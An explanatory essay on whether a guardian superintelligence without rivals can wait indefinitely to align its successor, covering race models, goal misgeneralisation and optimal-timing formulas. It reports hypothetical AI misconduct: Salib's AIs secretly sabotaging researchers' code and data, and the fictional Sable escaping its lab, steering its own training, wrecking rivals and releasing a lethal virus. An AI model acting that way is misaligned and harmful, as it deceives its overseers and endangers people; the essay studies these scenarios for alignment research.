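# Whether a guardian superintelligence without rivals can take all the time it needs to align its successor

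## The guardian, its successor and the claim that it need not hurry

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that protects humanity and can prevent competing powers from arising. "Superintelligence" means an intellect far beyond the best human minds at practically every kind of thinking, including science and strategy. Nobody has built a guardian, though Ben Goertzel's proposed "AI Nanny" is a similar design. Suppose that one exists and works as its makers hoped. It will eventually have reasons to become more capable, either by changing itself or by building a successor, and a botched successor could undo everything it protects. Some people worry less about this than about AI companies facing the same problem, because the companies are racing each other and they think a guardian without rivals can take all the time it needs.

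The standard name for a guardian in this position is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. A world government on Earth would not count if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to interfere, but many singletons might exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

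A singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and a guardian is one of the good ones. The term describes an agency's supremacy over all others, not its intelligence, so a singleton may have no equal and still not know how to build a more intelligent successor that shares its goals.

### Why an upgrade is an alignment problem

Alignment, in AI research, is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The makers are usually human, but an AI can also make a better AI, called its successor, which may be a new machine or a modified version of the old one. *Successor alignment*, a short AI Alignment Forum entry by elifland and niplav, defines its subject as the problem AIs have to solve in order to build more capable successors aligned to themselves. A guardian has to meet a stricter standard, because if its own goals are slightly wrong, a successor that inherits them perfectly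 will also inherit the error. For a guardian, successor alignment therefore means making sure that the successor pursues the goals the guardian's makers wanted the guardian to serve.

A machine can fail to pass on its goals even if it trains its successor exactly as it was trained itself. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) illustrates this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* with two imaginary machines, AI1 and AI2. AI1 was trained with an objective function, a formula that scores a system's behaviour and so steers its learning. The formula rewarded making paper clips. AI1 made them by bending metal, and came to care about the bending itself. AI1 then builds the more capable AI2 and trains it with the same formula. AI2 discovers that casting clips earns a higher score, and comes to care about casting. AI2 is an improvement by the formula's standard, but a dangerous failure by AI1's, because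 it will take metal away from bending.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. During training, an AI learns a goal that coincides with the intended one, and it keeps pursuing that goal when the two later differ. Researchers have seen this in small systems. Salib describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI earned its reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were now useless. The experiment shows that an AI can learn the wrong goal even when the reward formula is correct, but a toy game can't show how often a superintelligence would do so.

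The guardian could reply that it will skip the formula and hand over its real goals directly. Salib answers that in systems like today's, the learned goals are scattered across billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a system cannot pass on goals it cannot find. He grants that this holds for current machine learning and not for every possible AI. That concession matters a great deal here, since a superintelligence may be able to read its own workings far better than present-day researchers can read a language model. A guardian can therefore be presumed to face this difficulty but might overcome it, though doing so would still take work.

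The problem is much the same if the guardian edits its own code instead of building a separate machine. Salib sets aside whether the edited machine is still "the same" one, because what matters is whether the goals survive. A guardian that cares about humanity could gladly accept being replaced by a successor that cared just as much, but it should be appalled by an edit that let it survive without caring.

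The guardian might improve in milder ways, by running more copies of itself or using faster hardware, and leave its learned goals alone. Salib finds problems even here. Copies compete if their goal refers to themselves, as in "maximize the metal that AI1 bends". Two copies of the guardian would likewise have reason to compete if each wanted *it* to be the one protecting humanity, rather than wanting humanity to be safe. A mind that runs enormously faster also faces different opportunities and trade-offs, and may end up with different priorities. So there is no sharp line between an upgrade and ordinary growth. A guardian at fixed capability, meaning one that goes on working but does not make itself more intelligent, has to draw that line somewhere and not cross it.

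Goals can also change with the guardian's full approval, without any training run going wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that an AI able to rewrite itself will repair whatever it currently regards as a flaw. They imagine an AI that starts with something like human curiosity, thinks it over, and replaces it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. Their subject is AIs whose goals were doubtful from the start, so the warning applies less strongly to a guardian that started out well. But even that guardian would need good judgement about which of its goals to keep.

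A mistake may also be permanent. When readers raised self-modification, Salib replied that a successor with different goals would want to keep them rather than revert to the original. The successor would, by design, be stronger than the guardian. Salib doubts that an AI could spot a change of values just before it happened, and stop there, unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of reading a system's goals from its inner workings.

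Having no rivals makes a failed upgrade harder to correct. Bostrom points out that when a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and more flourishing societies offer a model for reform. A bad singleton faces none of these checks. The guardian is free from competition, but it also has no outside help if its upgrade fails, so it has a stronger reason than any company to get the upgrade right the first time.

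### Three kinds of hurry

Someone looking for a flat may be in a hurry because another couple viewed the place this morning and could make an offer tonight. This is race pressure, a reason to act sooner because someone else may act first. She may also be in a hurry because the lease on her old flat runs out on 30 June. This is a deadline, a date after which waiting is impossible or disastrous. Or her furniture may be in storage at a hundred pounds a month. This is a cost of delay, a loss that grows as long as she waits, with no particular date that matters.

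If the other couple buys somewhere else, the lease still runs out on 30 June and the storage company still sends its bill. How much calmer she can reasonably be depends on how large the bill is and how close the date is, and the couple's departure changes neither.

Race pressure is the most familiar reason to hurry in discussions of AI, and it could act on AIs as well as on people. A commenter on the essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* imagines an AI that would prefer not to build its successor but reasons that another company's AI will go ahead anyway. A guardian without rivals cannot reason like that, but it could still have other reasons to hurry, such as a known comet to deal with or people in its care dying of something that only a more capable system could cure.

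Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The patient's decline is reason enough to operate, even without competition from rivals. But the analogy assumes a world without superintelligence, and a guardian might already have treated much of the condition. The analogy therefore applies to a successor only to the extent that people still suffer or die from things the successor could prevent.

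### Risks of waiting and risks of upgrading

Much of what could go wrong during a wait is a matter of chance. A state risk is the danger that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *State vs. step risk* uses the example of asteroids. Unless somebody deflects them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year for it to happen. Upgrade risk, the one-off chance that an upgrade produces a successor with the wrong goals, is an example of what the entry calls a step risk or transition risk. This kind of risk arises from the move into a new state and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The distinction between state and step risks seems to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

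In an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, Andy Fitch said that people should address state risks as quickly as possible and handle transition risks as carefully as possible. A guardian considering an upgrade faces both kinds of risk, and the two pieces of advice conflict.

State risk does not fit neatly among the flat-hunter's reasons for hurry. An asteroid on a collision course would give the guardian a deadline if it knew the arrival date. Without that date, the guardian has to plan around a small chance of disaster each year, which is much more like the storage bill because it adds up the longer the guardian waits.

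According to the EA Forum entry, there is no general presumption for or against postponing a step risk, such as the risk of an upgrade. A guardian that sat idle for a million years would face the same risk at the end as at the beginning. The research it does in the meantime is what lowers the risk, so extra time is worth having only while that research is making progress.

Even so, comparing state risks with step risks seems to favour patience. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he thinks the state risks of the world before advanced AI are low relative to the step risk from AI, and that this is a big reason he is uneasy about fast progress in computer hardware. A guardian should lower the state risks further, at least those from war and human recklessness, while moving to something more capable would still be dangerous. To claim that the guardian need not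 hurry is to treat the remaining state risks as negligible next to the step risk.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the claim runs like this:

1. No rival exists or can arise.
2. Nothing else sets a date.
3. Waiting costs little by the guardian's own values.
4. The guardian can safely stay at fixed capability in the meantime.

Therefore the guardian can wait until it has solved successor alignment.

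If the guardian is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, the first premise is true by definition, but one can still doubt whether any real system would fit the definition, or go on fitting it. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, raises this doubt. It defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it for a finite time. Bostrom says only that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable, if surveillance and other security technologies become good enough to prevent internal challenges.

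Some threats involve no challenger, and those bear on the second premise. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, mentions a vacuum phase transition, a change in the physical state of empty space that could spread from a remote galaxy and destroy everything in its path. It might arrive at any moment, and he takes it to show that nobody can completely eliminate existential risk (the risk of humanity's extinction or the permanent loss of its potential). A guardian might have no better defence against this after an upgrade than before. If so, the threat would give it no protective reason to hurry, though any good the successor could do would still be worth having before the end came.

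Whether the third premise holds depends largely on what "the guardian's own values" are. A guardian that wants only to prevent violent deaths may lose almost nothing by waiting, but one that wants humanity to flourish has more to lose. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which means productivity and control over nature close to the highest attainable level. He suggests this could happen under a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A guardian that never upgrades, and never lets anybody else build something better, could become such a regime.

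A superintelligence of fixed capability might still advance human science a very long way while it waits to build a successor. Bostrom also describes a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice from day to day, since it would enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. The loss from waiting therefore depends on how much the guardian has to forbid and how much good is beyond its abilities.

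The fourth premise supports the first. While it waits, a guardian that stops improving must remain stronger than anything others could build in secret, and its goals must not change. Bostrom says of singletons in general that "all the eggs are in one basket", and if this guardian fails, there is no second one.

All four premises could be true and the guardian might still never align its successor, because they don't guarantee that the problem has a solution the guardian can find at its present level. Salib, who argues that many AIs would decline to improve themselves for fear of their successors, allows that the resulting pause may be very long or indefinite. The claim that the guardian can wait until it has solved the problem would then mean that it can wait forever, and the third premise alone would have to support that.

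### What "unlimited time" would have to mean

The guardian does not need endless time. If aligning its successor takes ten thousand years of research and the guardian is secure for a million, a catastrophe just after that million does not weaken the case for waiting. But the guardian does not know in advance how long the research will take. To be certain of finishing, it must be able to survive, with its goals intact and without rivals, for as long as the research might take. It cannot be certain of this if some threat is inevitable, however distant. Nor can it be certain if it faces a state risk whose yearly probability stays above some fixed level greater than zero, because even a tiny yearly probability adds up to a near-certainty over enough years.

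For a guardian to have unlimited time in the full sense, it must be able to survive any wait, and waiting must do little or no harm. A guardian could survive indefinitely and still be wrong to keep waiting if its research had stalled and billions of people were worse off without a successor. Each further year of waiting is justified only if the harm it does is no greater than the benefit of the reduction in upgrade risk.

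The claim can be read strongly, to mean that the guardian is under no time pressure at all, or weakly, to mean that it has far more time than competing companies have. Companies may lead one another by only months, so a guardian with a safe century would be far better off. A comet due in five hundred years, a modest loss with each passing year, or goals that need careful checking every few decades would each be enough to refute the strong reading. The weak reading would still hold if all three were true.

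The absence of competitors is good evidence for the weak reading, that the guardian has a lot of time. It is easy to mistake this for evidence that nothing could ever give the guardian a reason to stop waiting. Even the weak reading does not follow from the absence of rivals alone, because removing competition gives the guardian a lot of time only if competition was the tightest constraint. A guardian whose goals began to drift within a year of waiting would have less time than some companies do.

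## How rivals create haste, and what changes when there are none

A less careful AI company can overtake a careful one, so competing companies have a reason to cut their safety work short. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race between development teams. The model provides a good argument for a patient guardian, because we can see exactly how a rival makes a team careless and then remove the rival from the model.

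### Two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, c, with every value between zero and a maximum, µ, equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

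A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ, the spread of skill between teams, is large, a team gains little advantage by dropping its precautions. When µ is small, the most reckless team usually wins.

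In a simple example, two teams race with e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. Both start at total safety, so each expects to win half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a hundredth, its chance of winning rises by about a hundredth. Since winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, the team gains about 0.01. But it also accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have reason to make the cut, and both do.

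The teams eventually stop cutting safety, because winning is worth less when the winner's AI is less reliable. Once both teams have come down to s = 0.5, cutting another 0.01 gains a team 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and loses it the same amount. Neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. At this point, half of all races end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Both teams would prefer total safety, but if they returned to it, each would again have a reason to start cutting.

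For n teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, the equilibrium safety level is s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is total safety. If µ equals e, five teams choose s = 0.2, and four races in five end in disaster. With the same µ and half the enmity, two teams choose total safety. A race does not always make teams careless, since even at full enmity (e = 1) two teams choose total safety if µ is 2 or more.

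Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

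The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually mean more danger, but if each team knows only its own skill, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 6, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

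When every team knows every other team's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than that lead. If the leader is not too cautious, the second team would have to be so reckless to overtake that it prefers to lose. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 or more allows total safety. A guardian far enough ahead of its rivals could therefore be as careful as one with no rivals.

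### One team

A lone team wins whatever it does. Its payoff is the chance that its AI works, which is s, so it chooses s = 1. The formula for ignorant teams gives the wrong answer when n = 1 because it includes the benefit of overtaking a rival. With µ = 0.5 and e = 1, it would have a lone team take only half the possible precautions.

Neither skill nor enmity affects how much care the lone team takes. But the team has to know it is alone, because if it wrongly believed it had a hidden rival, it would still have a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge as the most helpful way to reduce their number. A guardian that replaces all the competitors takes this advice as far as it can go, leaving only one team.

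The result is weaker than it looks because the model leaves out time. The only drawback of precautions is that they set a team back in the race, so they have no drawback for a lone team. A working AI is worth 1 whether it arrives this year or in ten thousand years, and nobody dies or loses anything in the meantime. The model therefore assumes that waiting does no harm, rather than showing it. If waiting did even a little harm, the lone team would have to weigh that harm against the risk that further precautions would remove, and it might stop short of total safety.

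Teams in the model can also achieve total safety simply by choosing it, whereas a guardian would have to find out how to make a successor safe, and might fail.

### Six weeks in a race

Anthropic slowed down in late 2026 while racing other AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

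The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, according to an estimate made the next day by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of two to three days from the group's model, though the forecasters think this slightly too low. Anthropic postponed only one training run, while the rest of its research and development went on. Lifland also considers a rule that a company must wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. If Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but the effect of the six-week delay is clearly modest, even though Amodei regards the delay as a large sacrifice.

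Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. If China refused one and was determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should develop AI as slowly as it could without losing. This is much like the race model, in which the leading team takes as much care as its lead allows. A guardian with no rivals could take those years without needing an agreement.

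A guardian without rivals could still have reason to hurry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives several reasons for not stopping AI development altogether. One is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is race pressure. Another is that stopping would delay AI's great benefits, for example in medicine. Only the first of these depends on rivals, so the second would be just as strong without them.

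### Why a guardian might hold still

A guardian without rivals could still upgrade at the first opportunity, since greater capability is useful for almost any purpose. It needs a reason to wait, and fear of what its successor would do is an obvious one. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short forum post, argues that an agent should not create a more powerful version of itself if it cannot guarantee that the new version would share its goals. This applies whether the agent's goals are good or bad.

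Salib develops the same thought into a prediction about when AIs will improve themselves. The prediction depends on three abilities an AI might have: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI could acquire these abilities in six orders.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see danger, align | Improves, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
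| Improve, align, see danger | Improves without ever stopping | High |
| See danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See danger, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, see danger, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see danger | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The last column refers to the danger to humanity from an AI whose goals differ from humanity's. A guardian with the right goals would benefit most from learning to align early. It should fear the sequences in which self-improvement comes first, because it could then change itself before understanding what it might lose.

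Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because an AI should usually solve easier problems first. To see the danger, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must understand this and also do frontier machine-learning research. Alignment is harder still, because an aligned successor is only one of the many kinds of capable successor it could build. Likewise, most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, only a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs become roughly as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way".

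The last condition matters because an AI can understand the danger and still help. Salib, writing in 2024, notes that GPT-4 could readily explain the risks, including the risk that one AI poses to another. Yet Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, says AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematics on their chips and to write code for filtering data. Those models were helping to build their successors, perhaps because they lacked stable goals or did not connect the argument with the task in front of them. Either way, a guardian's makers could not rely on intelligence alone to make it show restraint. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib suggests working harder to build AIs that will recognise the threat and avoid it, and anyone building a guardian would be wise to do the same.

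A guardian would also be well past the level at which Salib expects the pause. He allows that people could build such an AI directly. He thinks the pause should be shorter for a more capable AI, which suggests that a guardian might solve alignment fairly quickly. However, he treats alignment as a single ability that an AI either has or lacks. A guardian might be able to align a successor slightly more intelligent than itself but not one far more intelligent. Each successor would then have to pause again to work out how to align the next.

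Even if each of Salib's AIs wants to wait, it has to worry that another will go ahead. He suggests that AIs could cooperate better than people do, for example by showing each other their code, and that there may be few of them to begin with. Human researchers might also go on building stronger systems, and Salib imagines the AIs secretly adding bugs to the researchers' code and spoiling their data. A guardian without rivals has no other AIs to persuade, and if it can prevent competing powers from arising, it can stop human projects without secret sabotage.

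### Gans's jungle

An earlier economic model also predicts restraint. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines a "jungle economy", in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. Humans occupy every level of strength from 0 to 1. An AI that wants to make paper clips starts at strength 0 and can spend resources to become stronger. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI continues until it is stronger than every human and owns everything.

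Gans then asks how the AI would gain power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, and that gaining power requires abilities specialised for it. Under these assumptions, the paper-clip AI would have to switch on another AI whose goal is power. The new AI would soon be stronger than its maker, and would use all its resources to become stronger still. The paper-clip AI would then make no paper clips, whereas it can make at least some by trading honestly. It therefore leaves the power-seeking AI switched off.

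The paper-clip AI in Gans's model would still switch on AIs that do research, such as one that looks for a way to turn wood into metal for paper clips. These research AIs have no power, so the paper-clip AI can withhold resources from them. They will not create a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason that the paper-clip AI will not. While it waits, a guardian could similarly give the work of aligning its successor to specialist systems that control nothing. But the research AIs in the model are harmless because Gans assumes that they have no power, and a system that could solve a problem too hard for a superintelligence might be harder to keep powerless.

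Salib says that the model relies on two strong assumptions. The first, that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower AIs specialised in gaining power, combines both of Gans's own assumptions. The second is that the AI cannot solve alignment, and Gans gives an argument for it. Suppose the paper-clip AI orders the new AI to collect resources, hand them over and stop. The new AI can never be certain that it has finished. It will not switch itself off if it thinks there is any chance that it will be needed again, and it will go on collecting power if it thinks it might need more.

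This shows that one simple instruction could fail, but it hardly shows that a superintelligence couldn't find a better one. Gans acknowledges a larger gap in that he does not know whether an AI could reprogram itself and still bind the new version to its original goals. If it could, it would have no reason to hold back, and the paper-clip disaster would again be possible. A guardian would be waiting for exactly that ability, so the model describes a guardian only until it solves successor alignment.

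A guardian also starts as the strongest agent in the jungle, while Gans's AI starts as the weakest. The comparison still holds because, as Gans points out, an agent of any strength would refuse to switch on a power-seeking AI that would end up taking everything. If a guardian really can prevent rivals, only an agent it creates itself could ever take everything from it.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with this difficulty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, the AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself from the company that trained it and runs it on computers that nobody is watching. When Sable tries to improve itself, it discovers that alignment is a problem for it too. Further training would change its goals, and it is not intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand and keep them.

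So Sable puts off the upgrade. Within months its main worry is competing AIs. It ruins rival companies' training runs, creates scandals and introduces flaws into their chips, but it cannot reach some military laboratories whose networks are cut off from the outside world. It then arranges the release of a virus that kills a tenth of humanity, including many AI researchers, within six months. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to write a more intelligent version of itself that keeps its preferences. It repeats the process and rapidly becomes a superintelligence.

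The story's details are meant as illustrations and are not evidence that a real AI would do any of this. But the story includes a response to competition that the race model leaves out. In the model, a team under pressure can respond only by lowering its own safety, whereas Sable refuses to risk its goals on a hasty upgrade and attacks the competition instead. An AI that delays upgrading may even have more reason to attack, since others can overtake it while it waits. Caution about upgrading therefore doesn't show that an AI is peaceful. A guardian starts with the security that Sable kills to get, and if it lost that security, it might be tempted to do terrible things to regain it.

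### Safe improvements and careless AIs

Sable changes while it waits. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes an extract from the book in which Sable experiments with specialist versions of itself, each more intelligent in a single field but mentally crippled so that it will obey. Sable uses one that specialises in biomedicine to design the virus. Even before its escape, Sable repeats certain thoughts so that the company's next round of training will strengthen them. An AI that is afraid to build a full successor can evidently become more capable without one.

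If enough kinds of self-improvement are safe, an AI could improve a great deal without solving alignment, and the pause that Salib predicts might hardly be noticeable. Salib concedes part of this objection. He describes faster hardware as a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement, although he thinks that even a change of speed could alter an AI's priorities.

This objection also applies to a lone guardian, because it can buy faster machines and build specialists just as a competing AI can. If such improvements really are safe, it can use them to speed up its research and become more capable while it waits. But it has to judge for itself which improvements are safe, and a long series of small changes could lead it to a successor that it would never have agreed to build in one step. It has no rivals pushing it to take the next small step, but it may still want to.

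The other objection is about AIs that do not care what their successors want. KvmanThinking (2025), in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, asked how an AI could improve itself while keeping its values if it would already need enough intelligence to take over the world. A commenter, faul_sname, replied that the first AIs to improve themselves may be ones that do not mind losing their values. If 99 out of 100 AIs refrain from building a successor, the hundredth will build one, either because it does not care about the successor's goals or because it wrongly believes they will match its own.

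KvmanThinking answered that anything with goals wants them advanced, and so would care what its successor wanted. Others in the same discussion doubted that real AIs would be so consistent. Faul_sname argued that an AI agent told to speed up a piece of code will normally do it, and is very unlikely to investigate whether somebody might use that code to train a competitor. Another commenter, Josh Snider, pointed out that the AIs' own wishes may not matter, because their makers will have them do the work anyway.

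I think this is the more damaging objection to Salib, because it needs only one exception among many AIs. It mostly doesn't apply to a lone guardian. If only one AI can build a more capable successor, and that AI cares about its successor's goals, no careless AI can go ahead in its place. The guardian's human makers can't order the work elsewhere either, so long as the guardian can prevent rival projects. All this depends on the guardian caring about those goals, which its makers would have to ensure, and on it remaining without rivals.

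Having no rivals protects a guardian less well against a mistaken belief that its successor is safe. Suppose that each of 100 AIs independently has a 1% chance of making this mistake in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%, while a lone guardian's chance is only 1%. But if the guardian reconsiders the question every year for a century, with the same independent 1% chance of error each time, its chance of making the mistake at least once is also about 63%. It could reduce this chance by learning from its research, or by checking its conclusions for many years before acting on them, but having no rivals would not be enough to reduce it.

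## How long to wait when both waiting and upgrading carry risk

If research makes an upgrade safer over time while the dangers of waiting add up, there should be a best time for the guardian to upgrade. A small model from 2021, which Bostrom credits to Binder, calculates the best time for humanity to switch on its first superintelligence. A guardian deciding when to upgrade faces the same kind of choice.

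### The best moment to upgrade

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that disaster strikes while the guardian waits. The upgrade risk, p, is the chance that an upgrade made now would go wrong. It starts at p₀, and research lowers it at a steady rate, g, so that after t years

p = p₀e^(−gt)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and has nothing to do with enmity. If g is 10% a year, the upgrade risk halves about every seven years.

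Binder assumes that a successful upgrade ends all danger for good, that a failed one destroys everything, and that nothing else matters. To succeed, the guardian has to survive until it upgrades, which has probability e^(−ht), and then the upgrade has to work, which has probability 1 − p. So

chance of success = e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Suppose the guardian considers waiting one more year. Research during that year will lower the upgrade risk by about gp. But there is also a chance h of a disaster, which would cost the guardian the 1 − p chance of success it has now. It should keep waiting while gp is larger than h(1 − p), and upgrade when the two are equal. Solving gp = h(1 − p) gives the upgrade risk at which it should act:

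p* = h/(h + g)

The risk falls from p₀ to p* at the rate g, so the best wait is

t* = ln(p₀/p*)/g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If p₀ is already below p*, the guardian should upgrade at once. In Binder's own example, h is 0.1% a year and g is 10% a year, so p* is about 1%.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives an informal version of the trade-off, in which delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. But the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk from AI is falling, which this version leaves out.

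Rivals also create haste because a government that fears for its own survival has a higher h than humanity as a whole. With an h of 1%, it would accept an upgrade risk of 9%, while humanity, with an h of 0.1%, should wait until the risk falls to 1%. Publishing a new safety technique could then do harm if it made the technology just safe enough for that government to go ahead. A guardian without rivals has no such government to worry about, but it could also upgrade too early if it counted every threat to its own position as a threat to humanity.

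### Decades or millennia

Here is what the formulas give for a guardian whose upgrade would have a 50% chance of going wrong today.

| Hazard per year (h) | Rate of fall in upgrade risk (g) | Upgrade risk to accept (p*) | Best wait | Chance of disaster during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 9% | 17 years | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 39 years | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 85 years | 0.09% |
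| 2 in 10 billion | 10% | 2 in a billion | 193 years | 4 in 100 million |
| 2 in 10 billion | 0.1% | 2 in 10 million | 14,700 years | 3 in a million |

An annual hazard of 2 in 10 billion means one disaster every five billion years on average. A guardian facing that hazard is 50 million times safer than one facing a hazard of 1 in 100. With the same rate of research, it should wait only 11 times as long, because the wait grows with the logarithm of safety. If g is 10%, making the world ten times safer adds about 23 years to the wait.

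The speed of research affects the wait far more than how dangerous the world is. When g falls from 10% to 0.1%, the wait grows from 193 years to 14,700. A guardian estimating how long to wait should therefore look mainly at its own research.

If research is extremely slow, the optimal wait becomes shorter again, because waiting brings little progress. With p₀ at 50%, the longest optimal wait in the model at any research speed is about 0.23/h, where h is the annual hazard. This is 230 years at a hazard of 1 in 1,000, and 1.2 billion years at 2 in 10 billion. The optimal wait is always finite, but this limit hardly restricts the guardian when the hazard is very low.

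A guardian that is unsure of its numbers should lean towards waiting, because upgrading too late lowers the chance of success less than upgrading too early. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year and a g of 10%, the best wait is 39 years, which gives a 95.2% chance of success. Upgrading 20 years too early lowers that chance to 90.9%, compared with 94.1% for upgrading 20 years too late. At a hazard of 2 in 10 billion a year, waiting 10,000 years too long would add only two in a million to the chance of disaster.

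The guardian would certainly be unsure of g. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, even when humans do the research. Gan models an AI company that promises to keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to run no more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. The 12 months stand for the company's lead over a rival. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to forecasters' judgments, and finds that if the true figure is less than 57% of the fitted one, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy. A guardian without rivals can drop the 12-month limit and make up for slow research by waiting longer. This advantage is probably the best argument that it need not hurry.

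Gan also calculates the value of one more month of waiting as the future danger that a month's research would remove, minus the danger of standing still for that month. The company's development would take 18 months at full speed. With its usual share of effort going to safety, a pause reduces total risk only if it starts before about month 16, because by then the company's current model is dangerous and most of the danger that research could have prevented has passed. For a well-made guardian, by contrast, standing still is fairly safe and most of the danger lies in the upgrade ahead.

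The model simplifies by holding g steady. Researchers usually solve the easiest problems first, and if the guardian's progress slows, it should accept a higher upgrade risk than the formula gives. Unless progress almost stops, it may still have to wait longer, because the risk falls more slowly. The guardian should also look more than one year ahead. If it is in a lull but has good reason to expect a breakthrough in 30 years, waiting 31 more years could be well worth it even if waiting only one would not be.

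### A successor that only reduces the danger

Binder assumes that a successful upgrade ends all danger, which leads to an odd result when research has stalled completely (g = 0). In that case p* is 100%, so the guardian should make any upgrade that is not certain to fail, because a constant hazard will eventually destroy everything and the model assigns no value to the years before then.

This advice is poor for a guardian because the guardian has already removed many dangers, and its successor would remove only some of the rest. Let the annual hazard rate be h₀ before the upgrade and h₁ after a successful one, and suppose the guardian wants to maximize humanity's expected survival time. A constant hazard h gives an expected survival time of 1/h years, so a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year gives 1,000 years.

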